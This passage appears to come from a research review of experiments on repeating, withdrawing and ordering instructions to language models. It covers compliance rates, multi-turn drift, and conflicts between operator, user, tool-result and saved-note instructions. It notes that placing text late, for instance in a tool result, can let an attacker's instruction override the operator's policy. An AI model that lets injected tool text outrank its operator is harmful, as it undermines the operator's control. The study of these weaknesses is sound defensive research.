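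Lavrenko tested all eight combinations of the three positions for the instruction, from no copies to all three, with 16,800 planned responses. All but 154 finished normally. A program checked whether each response did what all eight headings required. It looked for visible features of the text, such as a distinct alternative diagnosis, and did not judge whether the medicine was sound.

| Where the instruction appeared | Copies | Passed all eight checks | Correct final answer |
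|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Not applicable | 60.90% |
| System message | 1 | 88.81% | 60.38% |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.57% | 59.62% |
| After the question | 1 | 89.29% | 60.62% |
| System message and before the question | 2 | 91.52% | 60.33% |
| System message and after the question | 2 | 94.52% | 60.62% |
| Before and after the question | 2 | 93.48% | 59.67% |
| All three places | 3 | 93.24% | 60.14% |

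On average, 90.22% of responses passed with one copy of the instruction and 93.17% with two, a gain of about three responses in every hundred. That gain is about 30% of the failures that remained with one copy, but the share is large only because few responses failed.

### Separating copy count from recency

A single copy of the instruction just before the question had a pass rate about three percentage points higher than a single copy after it. If recency alone determined compliance, the copy after the question would have worked better, because it was closest to the reply. However, medical questions are short compared with a 50-turn conversation, so a copy before the question was never very far from the reply. The result shows that the last position has no automatic advantage in a short prompt, but it leaves open what happens after thousands of tokens.

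The four conditions with a copy after the question allow a cleaner comparison, because the latest copy stays in the same place. Adding one earlier copy raised compliance by four or five percentage points, which recency can't explain. Adding both earlier copies raised it by no more than adding one did.

Other rows of the table suggest that the arrangement of the copies matters more than their number. When both copies came before the question, one of them in the system message, responses passed 91.52% of the time, slightly less often than with the single copy before the question. The two pairs with a copy on each side of the question did best, as causal masking would lead us to expect. However, adding a copy after the question to the one before it raised the pass rate by less than a percentage point. With 2,100 responses in each condition, differences of about one point could be chance.

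Lavrenko's design can't completely isolate the effect of the number of copies, because each extra copy also occupied a new position and sometimes a new role. A stricter test would put two or three copies together in the same place and, in the one-copy condition, replace the extra copies with neutral text. If the number of copies matters by itself, the pass rate should still rise with more copies.

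Lavrenko describes the overall pattern as saturation, meaning that the first copy has most of the effect and later ones add progressively less. The formal test provides only weak support for this. It predicted the effect of several copies by adding up the effects of single ones, counting the condition without the instruction as 0%. For one copy in the system message and another after the question, this gives a pass rate of 178%, which is impossible, so the measured effect had to fall short of the prediction. Lavrenko acknowledges that on this scale the test can only rule out copies reinforcing one another. The better evidence for saturation is that three copies did no better than the best combination of two.

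### What the second copy cost

The second copy had no effect on how often the models chose the right answer. They got 3,793 of 6,300 answers right (60.21%) with one copy and the same number with two. Some responses changed, but the changes cancelled out. Out of 2,100 pairings of a model with a question, 170 had more correct answers with two copies and 171 had more with one.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the instruction's influence here. The models were right 60.90% of the time with no instruction, so following the headings didn't make their medical answers more accurate. A second copy of the instruction could have considerably increased its influence without changing accuracy.

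The share of responses that broke the rule against answering too early rose from 1.52% with one copy to 2.30% with two and 3.12% with three. The rate was low but kept rising after the pass rate for the headings had levelled off, so an operator who measured only the headings would see no harm from the third copy. The experiment doesn't show why early answers became more common.

Responses also grew longer, with the part before the answer going from an average of 201 tokens to 216. Another of Lavrenko's measures was how much of the question's distinctive vocabulary the model repeated before giving a provisional answer. That share rose from 73.44% to 74.81%, but adjusting for length reduced the gain to 0.36 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

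### Whether people notice the difference

Lavrenko also checked whether a person would see the improvements that the program recorded. The audit used 30 pairs of responses, each pair from the same model answering the same question. In each pair, the response to the prompt with one copy of the instruction had failed the automatic checks, and the response to the prompt with two copies had passed. An author without medical training compared the responses without being told which was which, looking only at whether each met the procedural requirement.

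The reader preferred the two-copy response in ten pairs and saw no difference in the other 20. This missed the target Lavrenko had set beforehand, which was for at least 28 of the 30 pairs to favour the second copy. The reader never preferred the one-copy response, which suggests that the program was detecting a real difference, but often one too slight for a person to notice. A reader can tell from context that a model has reconsidered its answer, while a program may need an explicit statement.

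We can't use these results to shrink the three-point gain by two-thirds, because Lavrenko chose only pairs in which the program had recorded an improvement and left out those with a recorded decline. With only one reader, we also can't tell how much readers would disagree.

Slight changes in wording can still matter when another program acts on the text. In a separate experiment, Lavrenko used software that scans a model's written reasoning for certain patterns and edits it before the model continues. Its rules covered sudden hearing loss caused by damage to the inner ear or nerve, which doctors treat with steroids. With the instruction in the system message, 84.2% of responses to 1,000 such cases mentioned a steroid. Adding a second copy of the instruction at the end raised this to 97.1%.

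The same change made the system worse on conductive hearing loss, in which something stops sound from reaching the inner ear. The share of responses that kept to this diagnosis fell from 78.6% to 73.8%. An instruction with too much influence could cause this by helping in the cases its author had in mind and doing harm in similar ones. But the editing software ran in both conditions, and it had no treatment rules for conductive hearing loss. Lavrenko thinks the second copy may have changed the model's reasoning in ways the software recognized less often. The scoring was also crude, since it only searched for particular words. Separating the instruction's effect from the software's would require also running both prompts with the software off.

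### Why compliance is not the same as weight

None of these experiments made the repeated instruction compete with another one, so they can't establish outsized weight by themselves. Nothing in Lavrenko's prompts gave the model a reason not to use eight headings, and it could use them without giving up anything else the user had asked for, so full compliance was reasonable to expect.

Once a model follows an instruction about 94% of the time, more copies can't raise that figure much, however much influence they add. Suppose the shopping agent already buys the cheapest kettle whenever the customer has no other preference. Ten more copies of the rule couldn't improve that record, but they might still change what the agent does when the customer asks for a kettle that will last. So even if compliance levels off in tests where nothing conflicts with the instruction, repetition could still give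 the instruction more weight when something does.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because better compliance can raise a rule's win rate even if the model gives the rule no more priority. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent overlooks its price rule in 10% of replies when the prompt contains one copy of the rule and in 5% when it contains two. When the agent takes the rule into account, it follows the rule in half of all conflicts with the customer's wishes. When it overlooks the rule, it always does what the customer wants. The second copy then raises the rule's win rate from 45% to 47.5% only because the agent overlooks the rule less often. Fewer oversights cannot raise the win rate above 50%, so if it rose to 70%, the second copy must also have changed how the agent resolves the conflict.

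## Experiments that restate an instruction during a conversation

In a long conversation, a reminder could restore the influence a rule has lost or give the rule more influence than it had at the start. To tell which has happened, we first need to know how well models follow a rule they receive only once.

### How far adherence falls without reminders

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using rules from real users such as "Don't use any pronouns". Another model judged each reply. This judge was right about 94% of the time on answers that the researchers had produced to follow or break a rule, and it mostly erred by marking compliant answers as violations.

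When the user gave one rule in the first turn and never changed it, average accuracy dropped by 26% between turn 1 and turn 50. It dropped by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. Part of the 63% drop comes from the scoring, because a reply had to satisfy every active rule and only one was active at turn 1. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, dropped by no more than 12% with a single rule but by 40% when rules were added one at a time.

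In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), a smaller model's rule-following declined much sooner. Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Users in these conversations also added, changed and withdrew rules, with up to three active at a time, so the model may have done worse partly because it had more to keep track of.

Canaverde and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. In the ten-turn version, average accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, even though each new rule appeared only once, after as many as 40 earlier exchanges. A single recent copy was therefore enough for the model to follow a rule about as well as at the start. If accuracy fell only because attention was diluted, it should have stayed low at turn 41, when a short rule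 makes up a much smaller part of the context than at turn 1.

But a replacement, unlike a reminder, has new content and signals that something has changed, which may make the model more likely to act on it. Accuracy also fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn, possibly because at turn 12, ten of the model's earlier replies had followed the old rule and only one had followed the new one. Canaverde and colleagues did not test this explanation.

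### Stating a rule once or in every turn

*DIAL* (2026) presents a way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction by editing the model's internal numbers as it writes. One of its tests also compares giving an ordinary prompt once with giving it every turn. Gemma-2-9B answered ten requests in a single conversation, and the prompt asked it to express a concept, such as superhero stories, in its answers. Two other models rated how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

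When the prompt appeared only in the first turn, the average rating fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2. By turn 10 it was 0.20, barely above the 0.16 for a model with no prompt. When the prompt appeared in every turn, the rating at turn 10 was 1.27.

Repetition made a large difference, but ten copies of the prompt at turn 10 produced a slightly lower rating than one copy did at turn 1. Repetition therefore seems to have restored the prompt's influence rather than increased it beyond its original level. A higher rating was possible, since adding the internal edits to the repeated prompt raised it to 1.62. However, the requests at turns 1 and 10 were different, and nothing in them conflicted with the concept.

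The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of recency, because by turn 10 the repeated prompt had appeared ten times, most recently in the current message. The conversation also contained nine earlier replies written under the prompt, which the model could have used as examples. The sharp fall at turn 2 may also mean that the model took the original prompt to apply only to the first request. If so, the later copies added the information that the instruction still applied.

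The researchers checked for some side effects by using an overall score that combined expression of the concept, fluency, and how well the reply answered the request. The score is low if any of the three is low. At turn 10, it was 1.34 with the prompt in every turn and 0.25 with the prompt given once. Repetition therefore didn't ruin the answers, though a smaller loss in fluency or relevance might not show in the combined score.

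### The influence of past replies

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) controlled the model's past replies by writing them into the conversation. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma2 27B, Llama3 8B and Llama3 70B in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns. In one version every past reply followed the rule, in another every reply broke it, and in a third the researchers used unchanged replies from existing question-and-answer datasets.

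Within each version, the rule appeared in every user message, only in the first, or not at all. A program then checked whether the model's final reply followed the rule. For half of the final questions, a natural answer would break the rule. For example, when the rule banned the word "hate", one question asked for the opposite of love.

All four models followed the rule most often when it appeared in every message and every past reply had followed it. But the past replies made more difference than the number of times the rule appeared. The two smaller models usually followed the rule if the past replies had, even when nobody had stated it. Compliance was much lower when the past replies had broken the rule. The two larger models depended more on the instruction itself.

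When models write their own histories, as in the *DIAL* test, their early replies can shape later ones. The repeated prompt shaped the early replies in that test, so some of the difference at turn 10 may come from better examples in the history.

Robinette and colleagues removed that problem but did not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of recency. They put the rule in every message, including the last, and did not test it in the last message alone. They also measured only compliance, so a reply that followed the rule but answered the question badly would still pass.

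### Restating a rule after the model breaks it

The same researchers tested what happens when a model breaks a rule once, five turns before the final question, after following it in every earlier reply. They compared six remedies, which they applied whenever they detected a violation. The table shows compliance at the end of 50-turn conversations.

| Response to a broken rule | Gemma 7B | Gemma2 27B |
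|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.50% | 31.79% |
| Repeat the rule in the next user message | 61.07% | 76.43% |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the rule | 60.71% | 75.71% |
| Correct the bad reply in the history | 61.43% | 40.00% |
| Explain the mistake, show a corrected reply and repeat the rule | 52.50% | 72.14% |
| Replace the history with a summary and state the rule | 58.93% | 79.29% |
| Process the rule separately and give it a fixed weight | 38.93% | 81.15% |

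With the rule repeated, Gemma2 27B's compliance after 50 turns was slightly higher than its compliance after only 10 turns without any remedy (73.93%). This took at most a handful of repetitions, because the model had only a few turns in which to break the rule again. Correcting the bad reply without restating the rule helped much less, so most of the improvement must have come from the repeated instruction.

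Replacing the history with a summary worked slightly better still. In the researchers' example, the summary left one copy of the rule, directly before the next question. The model therefore didn't need many copies to follow the rule, although the summary also made the context much shorter and removed the bad reply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) similarly advises users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

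The average combines large gains for some kinds of rules with smaller gains for others. For style rules, such as answering in bullet points, repetition raised Gemma2 27B's compliance from 1.54% to 87.69%. For security and alignment rules, most of which banned particular words or letters, compliance rose from 58.00% to 66.67%.

In the smaller Gemma 7B, compliance after 50 turns was 62.00% with those security and alignment rules repeated and 66.67% without the repetition. With 150 replies in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. The remedy that added an explanation and a corrected reply lowered compliance more, to 44.00% after 10 turns, compared with 60.67% without it. Robinette and colleagues suggest that restating a ban also repeats the banned word, which may teach a small model that the word is allowed. The same could happen when an operator keeps telling a small model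 never to mention a competitor.

The last remedy in the table changes the model instead of the text. It computes attention to the rule and attention to everything else separately, then gives the rule's result 60% of the weight. This worked best for Gemma2 27B but made Gemma 7B perform much worse, mainly because the smaller model often avoided the request. Giving an instruction more weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it more often.

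### How long a temporary reminder lasts

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* used only reminders that disappeared after one reply. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models each played a student with ADHD who described the school day to a friend over 28 messages, half of them from the student. Four models rated each block of four messages for visible ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The study included 1,200 conversations across six conditions.

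Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last. In two conditions, after the second, fourth and sixth blocks, the software inserted a reminder for the student's next reply. One reminder repeated the full description of the student. The other was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt.

Scores held up better in blocks that began with a reminder. With the full restatement, the average score rose by 0.82 points from the previous block, but it fell by 5.19 in blocks without one. With the short reminder, it fell by 0.55 in blocks that began with one and by 4.77 in the others. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the blocks without reminders include the steep drop near the start of the conversation. Still, the effect seems to wear off within a few messages.

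The researchers then ran 400 more conversations with five reminders instead of three. Only the denser schedule had a reminder at the start of the sixth block, where its average score was higher than the standard schedule's by 4.59 points with full restatements and 3.43 points with short reminders. Both schedules had a reminder at the start of the seventh block. Full restatements produced scores of 13.55 on the denser schedule and 13.22 on the standard one, while short reminders produced 12.18 and 10.93. The two extra reminders earlier in the conversation thus had little lasting effect. Because the software had removed their text, this comparison tests only their effect through the student's replies, not the effect of accumulated copies.

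None of the reminders returned the score to its starting level. One reason may be that each block contained two of the student's replies and the reminder covered only one. The scoring may also count some normal conversation as drift. Someone who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again, but the judges saw only the latest block, so they would find fewer symptoms.

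The effect of the reminder might have lasted longer if the text had stayed in the conversation, because the model would still have had it a few messages later. This would matter most when reminders are infrequent. None of the experiments in this section compares keeping a reminder in the conversation with removing it, so they don't show whether older copies add anything when the model gets a new reminder every turn.

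### What the reminder contains

The short reminder, which did not repeat the persona, slowed the later decline by 22–27% compared with no reminder. Repeating the full description slowed it by 35–38%. Much of the benefit can therefore come from directing the model back to an instruction already in its context. This makes it less likely that the number of copies alone explains the effect, although the short reminder still adds recent text about the persona.

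A third kind of reminder, which said what had gone wrong instead of repeating the whole instruction, worked much better than either. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first block and wrote two to four sentences about which symptoms to show more or less. This slowed the later decline by 87%, usually with no more reminders than the fixed schedule used. However, the same 18 questionnaire items guided the corrections and measured the results, so the model may partly have been learning to satisfy the questionnaire.

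The researchers also compared reminders sent on a fixed schedule with reminders sent only after the student's score had drifted. Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* also waits for particular events before it inserts a reminder, but it can watch for specific mistakes, such as declaring a task finished while items remain on its list. Such mistakes give more guidance about what the reminder should say than a general drift score does.

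Like most of these experiments, the persona study did not measure harm to other goals. The researchers did not check whether the conversations still sounded natural, and a student who brings up a symptom in every message would score well on their scale.

### Whether drift settles at a stable level

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift stops by itself and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. If that level is tolerable even without reminders, an operator may need only a few. They measured drift by comparing a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation. The measure is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

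In one experiment, three models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Averaged over the conversation, the models' difference from GPT-4.1 fell by 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.5% for Qwen2-7B and 11.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character. Its ratings rose by 0.47 to 0.74 points, so the reminders appear to have helped. The researchers tested only one reminder schedule, so the results don't show whether the second reminder added to the effect of the first or only took its place as the most recent one.

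The evidence for a stable level comes mainly from a second experiment, which lasted eight turns. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in drift from one turn to the next to the current amount of drift, D:

change in D = a + b × D

When b is negative, drift tends to fall after it has been high. The line predicts no change when D equals −a/b, so the researchers took this value as the stable level. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1. For Llama-3.1-70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although they describe the shift as consistently downward.

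A negative b is weak evidence that anything pulls drift back. The same equation can be written to predict the next turn's drift directly:

next D = a + (1 + b) × D

If b is −1, the current amount of drift doesn't affect the prediction for the next turn, which is always a. Random variation around an average would produce the same result. For Llama-3.1-70B, b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44, so 1 + b is −1.44. A small departure from the supposed stable level would then change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the level wouldn't be stable. Eight turns are too few to show whether drift settles at a stable level, and adherence in the *SEQUOR* conversations was still lower at turn 50 than at turn 1.

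In the eight-turn task, the system prompt conflicts with later instructions. The system prompt required three bullet points in a formal academic tone and made these constraints mandatory on every turn, but later instructions asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In the researchers' example, Llama-3.1-8B broke the word limit at turns 2 and 3, then met it again after a reminder at turn 4. The reminder supported the rule that should have prevailed, so this isn't evidence that the reminder had outsized weight. The study also compared probabilities instead of counting how often the model followed each set of instructions, which makes it hard to tell how much the reminders changed the outcome.

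### Rules that the user has withdrawn

A rule has no authority once a user withdraws it, so any influence it still has is outsized. Varshney and Yadav found that Llama-3.1-8B kept obeying withdrawn rules on 11% of the turns after a change. They left out rules that replies often satisfied by accident, such as a ban on a particular word.

The rate at which models followed withdrawn rules stayed between 9% and 13% throughout the conversations, while adherence to active rules kept falling. Users kept withdrawing new rules, so the steady rate doesn't prove that a withdrawn rule never fades. But an operator can't rely on a withdrawn rule to fade as fast as an active one.

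Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested whether a model still follows a rule after users withdraw it. Users asked for a program and gave a series of rules, each requiring an extra, empty function, then withdrew one rule and left the others in place. The model wrote nothing until the end, so it had no earlier replies to copy. With a delay between the rules and the withdrawal, Qwen3-8B still included the unwanted function in 1.1% of programs when there were two rules, 23.8% when there were five and 40.3% when there were eight.

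These rules were all different, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of repetition. A model may lose track of one cancelled rule more easily among many similar ones, or the active rules may suggest a pattern that the cancelled one also fits. The effect was already present when the rule was withdrawn, and Zhu detected no growth over the following turns.

Larger models did much better. Qwen3-Max included the withdrawn function in none of 600 programs, and Kimi K2.7 Code in none of 594. The failure may therefore mainly affect small models, at least for rules as simple as these.

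### Reminders that mention a cancelled rule

Varshney and Yadav also tested whether an up-to-date list of rules would help. Their software compiled the list and supplied it with each request, so the untrained model did not have to work out which rules still applied. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in 300 conversations.

| What the model received | Active rules followed | Withdrawn rules obeyed |
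|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| List of active rules | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| List of active rules, plus withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 87.1% | 38.0% |

Restating the active rules made the model follow them more often but did not stop it from obeying withdrawn ones. The rate of obeying withdrawn rules rose from 13.0% to 14.8%, which is within the range of chance. Explicitly listing the withdrawn rules as cancelled made the model obey them almost three times as often.

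Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that repeated text had outsized weight. The model was clearly told that the withdrawn rules had no authority, but their influence still grew. The experiment doesn't show that repetition was the cause, because mentioning a withdrawn rule once, shortly before the reply, might have had the same effect.

In Zhu's experiment, a single sentence saying that the old rule had been withdrawn had the opposite effect, reducing the share of programs with unwanted functions from 13.5% to 8.7%. With an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the rate was 14.0%. A note that offered a positive replacement for the old rule reduced it to 4.7%. The number of mentions could explain why Zhu's note helped and the "do not follow" list did harm, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and wording.

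Removing the old text worked best. When Zhu's software replaced the whole conversation with a fresh list of active rules, the withdrawn function appeared in none of 378 programs. But the share of replies without code that a program could read rose from 0.2% to 6.0%, and the average score on the coding checks fell by about three percentage points.

Restating rules every turn can also make a model less reliable if the model has to keep track of the rules itself. When Varshney and Yadav asked the untrained Llama model to write its own list before each reply, the list was correct only 0.3% of the time. It left out rules, invented others and never recorded that a rule had been withdrawn. Adherence to active rules fell from 79.3% to 58.7%.

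Training can make a model less likely to follow withdrawn rules, but training it to be more obedient may make it more likely to. When Varshney and Yadav trained Llama-3.1-8B on single-turn instructions, it followed more of the active rules, but the share of withdrawn rules it obeyed also rose, from 13.0% to 16.4%. Later training on full conversations raised that share to about 25%, even though the model could now list the current rules much more accurately. The share fell to 9.4% only after they trained the model on pairs of replies in which the worse reply obeyed a withdrawn rule.

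Suppose that at turn 50 the shopping agent's operator no longer wants it to prefer the cheapest option. With persistent reminders, 51 copies of the old rule remain in the context unless the software deletes them. With temporary reminders, only the copy in the system prompt remains, which the operator can edit directly. Neither Zhu nor Varshney and Yadav varied the number of copies of a withdrawn rule, so we don't know how much harder 51 copies would be to cancel than one.

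## Experiments with conflicting instructions: order, role and number

An instruction's weight shows most clearly when following it means breaking another one. A model may follow an instruction to write in English as readily as one to write in French when it gets only one of them, but if it gets both, its reply has to favour one. The share of replies favouring each language shows the instructions' relative weight.

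### An early test of system messages against user messages

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach with six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They put one instruction in the system message and a conflicting one in the user message, along with a task such as writing a blog post about Japan. In one pair, one instruction asked for English and the other for French. In another, one asked for at least 300 words and the other for fewer than 50. They tested each instruction in both messages so that a general preference for English, for example, could not decide the result.

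The models followed an instruction 75% to 91% of the time when no other instruction conflicted with it. When instructions conflicted, they followed the one in the system message in only 10% to 46% of replies on average, depending on the model, although it always had the higher authority.

Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised the rate at which GPT-4o followed the system message's rule from 47% to 64% on the shorter prompts, but Qwen-7B's rate rose only from 10% to 12%. Adding a copy of the task to the system message, without a second copy of the rule, lowered the rate in five of the six models, including GPT-4o, where it fell from 47% to 31%. An extra copy of neighbouring text can therefore reduce a rule's influence.

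The system message always came before the user message in these tests. A low rate of following the system message could therefore mean that the models gave the system role little weight, or that they preferred the later instruction.

### A conflict between five sources

Laddha and colleagues designed a set of experiments called WhoWins to separate these explanations. It has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. The experimenters keep the wording fixed and vary its presentation, including its order, role, label and division into messages. The instructions concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to format an answer, what order to do three steps in, or whether to carry out a restricted action.

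A model might choose an option because it suits the task rather than because of who asked for it. Geng and colleagues saw this kind of preference in all six of their models, which favoured lower case over capitals. The WhoWins scenarios therefore use options that should be about equally sensible, such as five meaningless folder names. AI agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed every batch.

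The experiments covered 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They had between 0.6 and 122 billion parameters and came from three families: Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning before answering, while the gpt-oss models always reasoned, which made 26 configurations. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies.

In the trial with five capitalization styles, Qwen3-8B had to write some data for a web service. The table shows where each instruction appeared:

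| Source | Where its instruction appeared | Style it required |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System message | camelCase |
| Repository configuration | Same system message | PascalCase |
| User | User message before the task | kebab-case |
| Tool result | Result of a configuration lookup, before the task | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE |
| Note saved from an earlier session | User message after the task | snake_case |

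Under the instruction hierarchy, the model should use camelCase. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B looked up the configuration again and then followed the tool result, writing the names in SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE.

The second lookup returned the same text as the first, so when the model wrote its answer, the context held two copies of the tool's instruction, one of which was the most recent text there. A single trial can't show whether the repetition or the recency affected the answer, but it shows how an agent can repeat an instruction to itself without anyone planning it.

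The win rates below count only decided replies unless the text says otherwise.

### Order and message boundaries

One experiment tested conflicts between the user's instruction and the saved note, both placed before the task. The two instructions and the task were in one message in half the trials and in three separate messages in the rest. The order of the two instructions also varied.

When conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time, and they followed it more often than not in all 26 configurations. When the same text was split into separate messages, the rate at which models followed the first instruction dropped by 20 to 61 percentage points.

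| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction wins, one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First instruction wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later message wins, with the task in varying positions | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |

The last row comes from a broader experiment with user instructions, tool results and saved notes, in which the task could come before, between or after the two conflicting instructions. Both Qwen families usually followed the later message, while gpt-oss followed the earlier and later ones about equally often. When both instructions came before the task, Qwen 3.5 favored the later one in eight of its 14 configurations and the earlier one in six.

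The task's position explains some of the difference between the two experiments. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the later instruction 91% of the time when that instruction came after the task, but 69% of the time when both instructions came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may look like a correction.

Splitting one message into three barely changes how far each instruction is from the reply. A preference for nearby text therefore can't explain why models follow the first instruction when the instructions share a message but often don't when they are in separate messages. The models may have learned that a later message often replaces an earlier one, whereas the lines of a single message usually belong together. That would fit the hypothesis that models learn this from conversations in which people change their minds.

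The system message showed the same pattern as other single messages. When it contained both the operator's policy and the repository configuration, and the two conflicted, the one that came second won only 11% to 36% of the time. If an operator adds a new rule at the end of a system prompt and forgets to delete the old one, the old rule may still win.

The effect of a reminder also depends on whether it arrives in its own message. Suppose the shopping agent runs on a Qwen 3 model and the customer asks for a kettle that will last. A reminder to prefer the cheapest option would probably have an advantage if it arrived in a separate message after the request. If the software added the reminder to the end of the customer's message, the request would have the advantage because it came first in that message. Real requests are often longer than the single lines in these experiments, so the effect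 might be weaker.

### Order when the instructions are compatible

A similar pattern appears when instructions don't conflict, including in closed models. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models more than 2,000 programming problems, each with five extra instructions about matters such as line length or documentation. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. When all five instructions came in one prompt, the models followed the first one best on average. When the user added them one at a time and asked for revised code after each, the models followed the last one best.

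The result for the last instruction has another possible explanation. A model that rewrites its code to meet a fifth instruction may undo something it did for the second. No later rewrite can undo its work on the fifth, so the final code would meet that instruction most often even if the model gave all five the same weight.

Adding instructions one by one also improved overall compliance, but fewer programs worked. On the everyday programming problems, GPT-5 followed all five instructions in 34% of tasks when they arrived together and 49% when they arrived separately. Averaged over all the models, the share of programs that worked fell by 9.3% in relative terms with separate instructions, compared with 5.8% with a single prompt. Restating a rule in its own turn could do similar harm if the model revises finished work each time, though the instructions tested here were new, not reminders.

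Compliance also depends on the order of the instructions. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave older models seven compatible instructions, arranged from hardest to easiest or the reverse. Llama-3-8B followed 61% of them with the hardest first and 53% with the easiest first. When the instructions arrived over several rounds, the difference grew to about 25 percentage points. These experiments changed the order of the instructions without repeating any, which shows that order can matter a good deal on its own.

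### How much the operator's authority counts

In the main WhoWins experiment, the operator's instruction (its policy or the repository configuration) always came first, in the system message or, for gpt-oss, in the developer message, which serves the same purpose. The conflicting instruction came later, from the user, a tool or a saved note.

The operator's instruction won 6% to 17% of these conflicts on Qwen 3 and 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5. It won 63% on the smaller gpt-oss model and 76% on the larger one. On Qwen 3, an early instruction from one of the other three sources won 11% to 31% of its conflicts with a later one. The operator's instruction won less often than those early instructions in every Qwen 3 configuration, so the system role gave it no visible protection.

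The gpt-oss figures are lower when they include every usable reply, since these models often took no action, usually replying with a request for missing content instead. By this measure, the smaller model followed the operator's instruction 35% of the time and the larger one 51%. The larger model still did better than Qwen3.5-122B, a model of similar size, which followed the operator in about 30% of usable replies.

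OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which may well account for its lead. The comparison can't prove that, because the model families also use different chat formats and ran with different settings.

Authority had some effect lower down the ranking. When each came first equally often, a user's instruction prevailed over one in a tool result 53% to 79% of the time. Part of that margin was unrelated to the conflict, since most configurations carried out even an unopposed instruction more often when it came from the user than when a tool returned it, by as much as 25 percentage points.

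### Moving the operator's policy to a later position

Laddha and colleagues also placed the operator's instruction after the conflicting one but still before the task. They compared the real system message with a user message containing the same text and the same label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment." The table shows how often the operator's instruction was followed in three of the configurations.

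| Model | System message, first | Labelled user message, first | System message, later | Labelled user message, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 10% | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 15% | 28% | 63% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

For gpt-oss, "system message" in the table means the developer message. Qwen 3.5's chat format rejects a system message that isn't first, so the researchers tested that family only in the other three arrangements.

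Moving the system message to the later position raised the operator's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. Every case had only one copy of the message, so this is the clearest evidence so far that recency can give an instruction more weight without repetition. Even with the message in the later position, the operator won more than half the time in only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations. The experiment had no condition that kept the early copy and added a late one, as a reminder does.

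The operator's policy should outrank all three instructions it conflicts with, so these gains correct a fault rather than give the policy outsized weight. But a later position can equally help an attacker's instruction in a tool result.

The best role for a late instruction depends on the model. OpenDev's developers put reminders in the user role because this produced better compliance than the system role in early experiments. The table shows a similar pattern for Qwen3-8B. On gpt-oss-120b, the same choice would have reduced the policy's win rate from 88% to 54%.

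The effect of the role also depends on the task. For instructions about which tool to call or where to save a file, an early system message did worse than an early labelled user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. For output formats, no configuration showed a clear loss, and both gpt-oss models gained 11 to 14 points from the real role. One possible reason for the difference between tasks is that the chat formats put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the real role places the policy beside those descriptions, while the labelled version comes after them. The experiment could not separate the effect of the role from that of the placement.

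### Stating the priority of each instruction

An operator can also tell the model which instruction to follow when two conflict. In another WhoWins experiment, the system message gave precedence to instructions with lower priority numbers. Two conflicting instructions followed as user messages, each with a priority number from 1 to 6.

The models followed the stated ranking 51% to 99% of the time. Larger models generally did better, and reasoning helped most of the Qwen models. Qwen3.5-122B followed the ranking 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. When nobody stated a ranking, the same model followed an early operator's policy in only 35% and 37% of conflicts. The two experiments differ in other ways, but one clear sentence about an instruction's priority may increase compliance more than repeating the instruction several times.

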